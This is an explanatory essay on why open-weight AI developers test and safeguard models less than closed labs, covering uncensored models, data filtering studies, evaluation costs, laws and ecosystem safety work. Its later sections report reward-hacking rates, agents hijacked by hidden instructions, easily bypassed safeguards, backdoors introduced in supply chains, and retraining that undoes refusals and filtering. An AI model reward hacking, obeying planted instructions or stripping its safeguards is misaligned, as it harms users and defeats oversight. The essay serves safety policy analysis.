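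The true share of malicious uses could be higher or lower than 25%. The malicious category includes content that exploits the lack of safeguards, as well as fraud and malware, so it may count some uses that are merely distasteful. It may also miss some fraud, since fraudsters have little reason to publish their code.

It is easy to sympathise with people who use these models to write fiction. A crime novelist needs murderers who sound convincing, and a model that interrupts the scene to advise against violence isn't much help. One more violent story usually does negligible harm. But Lin and colleagues found that people also used these models for erotic role play involving children, which a model should refuse whatever the user calls it.

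Security work gives a stronger practical reason for loosening a model's constraints, since defenders such as Hugging Face may need a permissive model during an attack. A large company can often get vetted access to a closed model instead, but a small hospital may not qualify, or may not want to send details of its weaknesses to anyone. An open model avoids both problems, but attackers can use it too.

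Safety researchers also need models without refusals, for studies like FAR.AI's. But this need supports making such a model more than it supports releasing it publicly, because a research group can share one with other researchers and still keep a list of who has it.

Dislike of imposed values is a serious reason to want an uncensored model. Someone who wants a poem about Taiwan has a fair complaint if a company trained the model to satisfy Chinese rules, and people outside California may distrust a Californian company's judgement about politics. Sokhansanj suggests that developers could offer models whose limits reflect the values of a person or community, so that users feel less need for a fully uncensored one.

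Most of these reasons support fewer refusals only on particular subjects. Neither the novelist nor the person who wants the poem needs working malware or a phishing script. But removing all limits takes less work than adjusting them one subject at a time, and it lets a publisher serve both novelists and fraudsters with the same file.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge from the training data

A developer can't stop people from removing refusals, but it can try to limit what the model learns about weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study led from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this approach. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used the full dataset for one model, and for the others they first removed documents that might teach biology relevant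 to weapons.

The filter first searched each document for terms on a list, and more than 90% of documents passed without further checks. The stricter version discarded the rest. In the milder version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. This second check used less than 1% as much computing as training the main model.

The researchers tested the filtered models with questions about fairly harmless biology, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The models did no better than chance on one form of the test, and they showed no overall loss in unrelated subjects. The researchers then retrained them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights). The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with defences added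 after training.

Those added defences are weak by comparison. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for making a model "unlearn" something withstand at most several hundred steps of hostile retraining. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that some fail by accident after retraining on a handful of unrelated examples. Harmless retraining didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A filtered model that someone turned into a clinical assistant might still lose its refusals, but it would be less likely to have dangerous knowledge to reveal.

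Users can get around filtering by supplying the missing information themselves. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a relevant passage, the models could use it to answer questions. A second defence helped, but nothing they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied information. They also taught models false biology, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest why filtering works less well on tendencies than on knowledge. Explaining a laboratory technique requires precise facts that appear in few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere. Their models were small by current standards and weren't trained as chatbots, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether anyone could make a weapon.

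Ten thousand training steps would not cost much either. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to obtain than the computing, since the material for their test cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. If they are right, filtering would mainly stop people without much money or expertise, and would do little to stop a government laboratory.

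### Follow-up studies in 2026

More recently, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to make the protection more precise by removing individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. At that size, the filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent figure was about a thirtieth. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which matters because a model might need to know something about a subject to recognise what it should refuse.

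Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second step to document filtering. At regular intervals during pre-training, they used some of the removed documents to push the model away from medical knowledge. They then measured how much medical text it took to retrain each model to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model size (weights) | Filtering documents | Filtering words and phrases | Filtering documents and suppressing knowledge |
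|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

The largest model with suppression needed about 20 times as much text as the one with document filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. If that trend continued, the method could be valuable for much bigger models, but nobody has tested it on one. The absolute numbers are still small, since two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pre-training data. On medical questions, suppression's advantage over filtering words and phrases had also disappeared by the end of a longer round of retraining.

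Maiwald and colleagues got a less encouraging result with protein models, which learn patterns in biological sequences the way a chatbot learns patterns in text. They removed virus proteins from the training data of models with up to three billion weights. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at everything else, and this effect was stronger in larger models. But retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. Removing data can't provide much protection when the same data is in public databases.

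Filtering would still suit many people who want fewer refusals, since a novelist, for example, can do without detailed virology. It is harder to apply to computer security, because the same knowledge helps people break into systems and repair them. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question. Maiwald and colleagues describe a possible answer, which is to confine risky knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer could then cut that part out before publishing the weights and keep a complete version for vetted users, such as a hospital's security team.

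## Explanations for the gap between labs and open developers

Some of the protections that open models lack are cheap. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues used to remove dangerous biology took less than 1% as much computing as training the model, and a sentence about known risks on a model card costs nothing. A shortage of money therefore can't be the only reason why open models usually come with less testing and fewer limits. There are at least five possible reasons:

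- **Cost.** Serious testing needs money and rare specialists, and most open developers have little of either.
- **Divided responsibility.** Many people handle an open model between training and use, so nobody in particular has to make it safe.
- **Loss of control.** Developers have less reason to build safeguards that users can remove.
- **Law.** Safety rules apply mainly to large developers.
- **Values.** Some open developers think that users, not the company that trained a model, should set its limits.

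If cost is the main cause, rich companies that publish their weights would be expected to test as thoroughly as closed labs, but if loss of control is the main cause, even these companies would be expected to neglect safeguards.

### The cost of a serious evaluation

Developers rarely publish what a dangerous-capability evaluation costs, but a rough estimate is possible for an open model about the size of DeepSeek's V3. Solaiman and colleagues say that running V3 takes eight Nvidia H200 chips, which cost about $32,000 each in early 2025, or $256,000 in all. Renting is cheaper for a short job. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each of the older chips it trained V3 on, so $3 an hour for an H200 seems reasonable.

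CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after GLM-5.2 was released, and the METR and Apollo teams now working inside the labs have six people each. The dangerous-knowledge questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost their makers more than $200,000. The estimate also assumes that an evaluator costs $300,000 a year including overheads, and that a full evaluation takes six people three months because they have to prepare new tests.

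| | Lean evaluation | Full evaluation | Publishing a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Three people for 22 days: $54,000 | Six people for three months: $450,000 | One person for two days, unpaid |
| Outside experts | None, using existing tests | New test questions: $200,000 | None |
| Computing | Eight chips for 22 days: $13,000 | 32 chips for 22 days: $51,000 | $100 |
| Total | $67,000 | $701,000 | $100 |

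The $100 is roughly what Maiwald and colleagues estimated for retraining a fairly small model. On these figures, evaluating a model costs between 670 and 7,000 times as much as publishing a modified one. Pricing the volunteer's two days at the evaluators' rate raises the cost of publishing to about $2,400 and lowers the ratios to about 28 and 290. The staff figures are the weakest part of the estimate because salaries vary a lot between countries. An uplift trial with human participants would cost extra.

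Modifying a very large model costs more than modifying a smaller one, but still much less than evaluating it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that retraining all of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. Providing that much memory takes 41 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $1 million to buy or about $3,000 a day to rent at $3 per chip per hour.

Cost is therefore a good explanation of why volunteers don't test whether a model would help someone make weapons, but it doesn't explain why they skip cheaper checks. Someone who has just retrained a model can spend an evening giving the old and new versions 50 harmful requests, then report how many each refused. Yet only 2.2% of the models in the Hugging Face study had any information on risks, limitations or biases.

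Whether a company can easily afford an evaluation depends on its size. DeepSeek estimated that the computing for V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. A full evaluation would add 12.5% to that, and a lean one 1.2%. DeepSeek would notice the larger expense, but Alibaba could easily pay it. More money also wouldn't immediately produce people who understand both language models and dangerous pathogens. The September 2025 field estimate put the number of full-time technical safety staff worldwide at only about 600, and presumably few of them were biologists.

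Open developers may also earn too little to fund much safety work. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, writes that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the money. He is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, a non-profit that campaigns for open models. The 4% figure may come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs developers' requests to different models. Closed providers took 96% of revenue there between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If so, the figure leaves out the many people who use AI in other ways. Still, anyone can host an open model and charge for it, so its developer will probably receive a smaller share of the revenue than a closed lab would.

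### Divided responsibility

Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot based on an open model. Meta trained the original, a researcher retrained it on medical conversations, someone else compressed it to run on cheaper hardware, and a software company built it into a product. Meta tested a different version from the one the clinic uses. The researcher may never have expected patients to use the model, and the software company may assume that one of the other three checked it.

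Casper and colleagues point out that these chains often cross national borders and that a single participant can introduce a harmful behaviour, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave in response to a particular phrase. It may then be hard to establish who is accountable. Closed models can also have several contributors, but one company usually coordinates them.

A user who runs an open-weight model takes over much of the work that a lab would do for its customers. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists this work as access controls, logging, monitoring, red-team testing and policy enforcement. A large bank can probably do all of this, but a small clinic can't, and the clinic depends on the choices of those who handled the model before it.

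Divided responsibility explains the gap well for community-modified models, but poorly for the companies that train open models. DeepSeek, for example, can run any test it likes before it publishes its weights and outsiders can modify them. Having a single responsible party doesn't guarantee good oversight either. xAI is responsible for its own models, yet the Future of Life Institute gave it an F for governance.

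### Loss of control after release

An open developer can't recall its weights after release, so it has good reason to test more than a closed lab does. But it benefits less from building safeguards, because a determined user may be able to remove a model's refusal training in an afternoon, even if the company spent a million dollars on it.

A closed lab also has more to lose if someone misuses its model. The person misusing it is a customer, so a journalist or prosecutor can ask why the lab didn't notice, whereas an open developer may never hear about the misuse.

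Some dangerous users choose the best commercial model, and a lab can interrupt them by revoking their access. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had closed the accounts of a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its Claude Code tool for espionage. Krikorian argues that closed labs exaggerate the value of this control because it affects only their own customers, and the people they fear were never customers. His claim is too broad, as the Anthropic case shows, but he is right that a lab can't stop these users from continuing with an open model. The value of revoking access therefore depends on how much worse that model is.

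The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimates open-weight models trail frontier models in cyber abilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The seven-month figure comes from tests on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute considers this figure weaker evidence because the tests cover fewer scenarios.

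Developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. This explains why open developers don't monitor accounts, since they usually have none to monitor, and it may also explain why they put less work into refusals. It doesn't explain missing evaluations, because OpenAI faced the same loss of control with gpt-oss and responded with a worst-case study. Developers can also keep control for longer by letting outsiders test a model before they release the weights, as Z.ai and Mistral have both done. This is a form of staged release, which Casper and colleagues want researchers to develop further.

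### Legal thresholds and exemptions

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act's open-source exemption removes the first two requirements if the model has a free and open-source licence and the provider publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude providers that charge for the model from this exemption.

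The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the provider can contest this and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Llama 3.1 405B exceeded the threshold, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's V3, the basis for R1, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold, although R1 performed close to the frontier when it came out.

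The Act requires dangerous-capability evaluations only for models above the systemic-risk threshold, whether open or closed. The exemption could therefore explain thin documentation for smaller open models, but not why a model wasn't tested for weapons capabilities.

The Commission's guidelines also treat someone who modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original figure isn't available, the cutoff is a third of the relevant general threshold. A modifier who exceeds this cutoff is responsible only for the modification if the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, but takes on the full systemic-risk duties if the original is above the systemic-risk threshold.

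Almost no volunteer will use a third of the computation that went into training the original model. If that model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier retraining all its weights would need 5 trillion to reach the limit. The 8,000 consultations used to train the clinical assistant would total about 10 million tokens if they averaged 1,250 each, which is 500,000 times below the limit. Someone who edits out refusals directly may use even less computation. The limit depends on how much computation a change takes, which has little to do with how much the change affects safety.

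California's SB 53 and the final version of New York's RAISE Act set higher thresholds, which are the same in both laws, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

| Law | Computing threshold | Annual revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations for presumed systemic risk | None |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ for a frontier model | More than $500 million for a large frontier developer |
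| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ for a frontier model | More than $500 million for a large frontier developer |

In New York, any frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework and register with the state. The revenue of affiliated companies counts towards the $500 million threshold for large developers. The law applies regardless of where a company has its headquarters, so it could cover a Chinese developer whose model runs in New York. It exempts some academic research.

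The computing total includes later retraining as well as the original run. Read literally, this might make someone a frontier developer for slightly retraining an open model that already exceeded 10²⁶ operations. It isn't clear that New York intends this or would enforce it. Most modified models aren't affected, because even Llama 3.1 405B used less than half that much computation.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for OpenAI, but the first is about $300,000 more than a full evaluation costs. The fines could therefore give a medium-sized open developer that crossed the threshold a reason to test its models.

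Laws can't have created the gap, because Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. But laws may now preserve it. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers some closed frontier models and no open ones so far. China's rules apply to open models, but Graham Webster of Stanford says they focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. A Chinese developer that follows them carefully may still do little about cyberattacks.

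The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also aim its strictest rules at the largest companies. In July 2026, Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in *AI #179 Part 2* that its full licensing scheme would apply only above very high revenue and AI spending thresholds. Supporters of open models objected that a regulator could lower the thresholds. Mowshowitz replied that no law can deal with catastrophic risks while letting everyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides. He is right if an open model can cause a catastrophe, but if the worst likely harm is much milder, a law could exempt open models with little risk. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much harm testers find these models can do.

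### Who should set a model's limits

Some developers publish permissive models because they want to. In July 2026, 35 companies, including Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed an open letter warning the US government not to restrict open models too much. Krikorian writes that Mozilla signed because it agreed that openness could be one of the most important paths to safety. The UK institute also lists privacy and the freedom to adapt a model among the benefits of user control.

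If users should decide what a model does, a developer has no duty to train it to refuse everything someone might misuse. This view seems to fit Mistral's permissiveness about cyber work. It also fits many of the people who publish uncensored models, though nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of them what limits they would accept. Some publishers who write about freedom on their model cards may mainly want downloads.

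Developers who believe users should choose their own limits still have a reason to test their models. A hospital, for example, can't set sensible limits on a model unless it knows how the model behaves without them. A developer could train a model to refuse very little, measure how it responds to dangerous requests, and publish the results so that users can add their own limits. Different values can therefore explain why open models refuse less, but not why so many have no published safety results.

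### Comparing rich and poor, open and closed developers

Most frontier labs are closed and could pay for full evaluations of their leading models as a routine expense, while most people who modify models have little money and publish their work. A simple comparison between labs and volunteers therefore can't separate the effects of openness from those of resources.

| | Publishes the weights | Keeps the weights private |
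|---|---|---|
| **Rich** | OpenAI with gpt-oss, Alibaba with many Qwen models, Nvidia and probably DeepSeek | OpenAI with Astra, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and, for its leading models, xAI |
| **Poorer** | Ai2 with Olmo, EleutherAI and individual modifiers | Small firms with private models, and customers who retrain a lab's model on its servers |

gpt-oss is the most useful comparison because OpenAI makes both open and closed models with the same safety staff. The company's worst-case study is evidence that publishing the weights doesn't prevent serious testing if the developer already has the people and money. But OpenAI published a model weaker than its best one. It might have been less willing to release gpt-oss if the study had found a large added danger, so one success doesn't establish that open release would work equally well at the frontier.

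DeepSeek had the skill to train R1 and probably the money to test it thoroughly, but it didn't present an evaluation comparable to OpenAI's and published no release conditions until December 2026. It may have introduced them in response to its models' growing abilities, to criticism or to pressure from the Chinese government. DeepSeek still publishes weights, so a rich developer can change its safety policy while continuing to release open models.

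Ai2 has far less money than OpenAI, yet it publishes the training data for its Olmo models, while frontier labs keep theirs secret. This is rare even among open developers. None of the 16 notable open releases counted in Mozilla's report came with the full information about data that the Open Source Initiative requires. Ai2's example suggests that good documentation depends more on a developer's willingness to share than on its wealth. The example is less informative about dangerous-capability tests, because Olmo models are usually too weak to need the most expensive ones.

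xAI has enough money to test its models and keeps its best ones closed, but it still received an overall F from the Future of Life Institute. Closed weights and large resources make safety work possible without making anyone do it.

A newer comparison of models' behaviour gives similar results. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task). iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports reward hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for two Anthropic models. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's closed Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Several open models were also among the worst.

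In a test of whether hidden instructions could hijack AI agents, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world and has published a safety framework, so lack of money is unlikely to explain that result. Nemotron may instead be a smaller model meant for other uses.

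Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter has also chaired OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is a possible conflict of interest when Gray Swan ranks OpenAI's model first. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls its findings. It developed 12 of its new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model scored poorly, so collaborating with Gray Swan doesn't seem to guarantee a good score.

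Evidence is hardest to find for poorer closed developers, because small firms with private models have no public repository for researchers to survey. Many of these firms may do no more testing than volunteers do. If so, resources would explain more of the gap than openness. Alibaba could provide another test, since it released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. If it now reports more testing with much the same staff, openness was probably part of the reason it reported so little before.

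### Safety resources in the open ecosystem

Defenders of open models argue that counting only developers' own tests leaves out most of the safety work. Outsiders do some of that work, and they need access that closed labs rarely give them.

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked at how researchers use this access. They reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models and found 258 uses that required the weights, in 242 different papers. For comparison, they examined 137 papers that used closed models. They then sorted what researchers did with the models into eight types:

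| Type of use | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Prompting a model and studying its answers | Ordinary access is enough |
| Fine-tuning it; examining its internal workings | Mostly needs the weights |
| Continued pre-training; compression; combining models; measuring hardware performance; other modifications | Needs the weights |

Researchers with closed models did almost nothing except prompt them. Open models are much more useful for studying why a model refuses a request or how retraining affects refusals. Open weights also let other researchers repeat an experiment years later, when a lab would have withdrawn a closed model. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, accounted for 49 of the 258 uses.

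The study measures research in general, so it doesn't establish how much safety work open models make possible. Some of this research, such as compressing a model or measuring hardware performance, has little to do with safety. Fine-tuning and examining internals are the most useful types for safety research, and they are also the two that closed labs already allow to a limited extent. Labs could provide some of the benefit of open models by giving researchers better access, though they would still choose the researchers and could withdraw permission.

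Governments also test open models without needing the developer's help. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July 2026 the US and UK institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. According to the article, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most severe outcome, while the strongest closed models did so 20 times on average with their safeguards off. Such tests can correct exaggerated fears. But CAISI completed its work on GLM-5.2 three weeks after release, too late for any warning to stop publication.

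Hugging Face forbids illegal content, lets uploaders require users to request access, and labels some models as not suitable for every audience. In 2022 it disabled GPT-4chan, a chatbot trained on abusive forum posts. But its rules are closer to a publisher's than to a lab's release process. It doesn't require a safety test before someone uploads a model, and it hosts thousands of models advertised as not refusing requests.

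Open developers also share filters. Mistral's Shieldstral is a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size. A school could forbid sexual content and a publisher of crime fiction could allow violence, without either training a new model. Letting users set their own rules answers the complaint that a few companies impose their values on everyone, but it doesn't stop attackers, who will leave the filter off.

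The strongest practical example is Hugging Face's defence against an attack in July 2026. The company used GLM-5.2 after a commercial frontier model had refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The closed model's safeguards hindered a defender during an emergency, and vetted access is little help to a company that hasn't applied for it before an attack begins.

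Hugging Face's chief executive thinks such systems could stop millions more attacks, but Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that claim overstated. He argues that attackers adapt faster than hospitals, which is convincing for organisations without engineers who can deploy a new model within hours. One successful defence can't establish whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Counting the attacks in which each used open models would help, but victims often don't know what the attacker used.

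### Arguments for and against concentration

Keeping the most capable models in a few companies can give defenders a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, which they used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 then gave strong abilities of the same kind to anyone who downloaded it, and Anthropic's researchers found its safeguards easy to bypass. The UK institute estimates that such a head start lasts four to seven months. That is long enough to repair many flaws in widely used software, though some hospitals and small companies will take longer to install the repairs.

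A few large companies are also easier to supervise than thousands of uploaders. A state can require OpenAI to register, ask it for documents and take it to court, but it can do little about an anonymous account that publishes a modified model from another country.

But concentration leaves those few companies largely judging their own work. They choose most of the tests, interpret the results and make money if they decide to release the model. Each mistake also affects more people, because everyone depends on the same few companies' decisions.

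The labs' warnings about open models also serve their interests. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against monopolies, says that many of these views on safety are sincere, but that the companies lack strong protection against cheaper rivals. The timing of the warnings can also look awkward, as when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in August 2026 that open models with strong cyber skills would make threats worse, a few weeks after OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

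Companies that back open models also have financial interests. Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the July letter, sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, and Microsoft rents out servers. A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, and CAISI's tests support part of what Anthropic says. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open model.

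There are options between limiting models to a few closed labs and publishing them without restriction. Özcan and colleagues propose that the evidence required for open release should rise with a model's abilities. Weak models could then stay as open as they are now. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they add that developers might give some weights only to verified users. It is hard to decide who should set the requirements and check the evidence. Without an outside reviewer, a company would still judge its own model, though under stricter rules.

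New York has started to set up a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' safety frameworks, The Paypers reports. The center has $55 million in donations and capital. Half of that would pay for about 39 full evaluations at $701,000 each, enough to test the main open and closed releases for a year or two.
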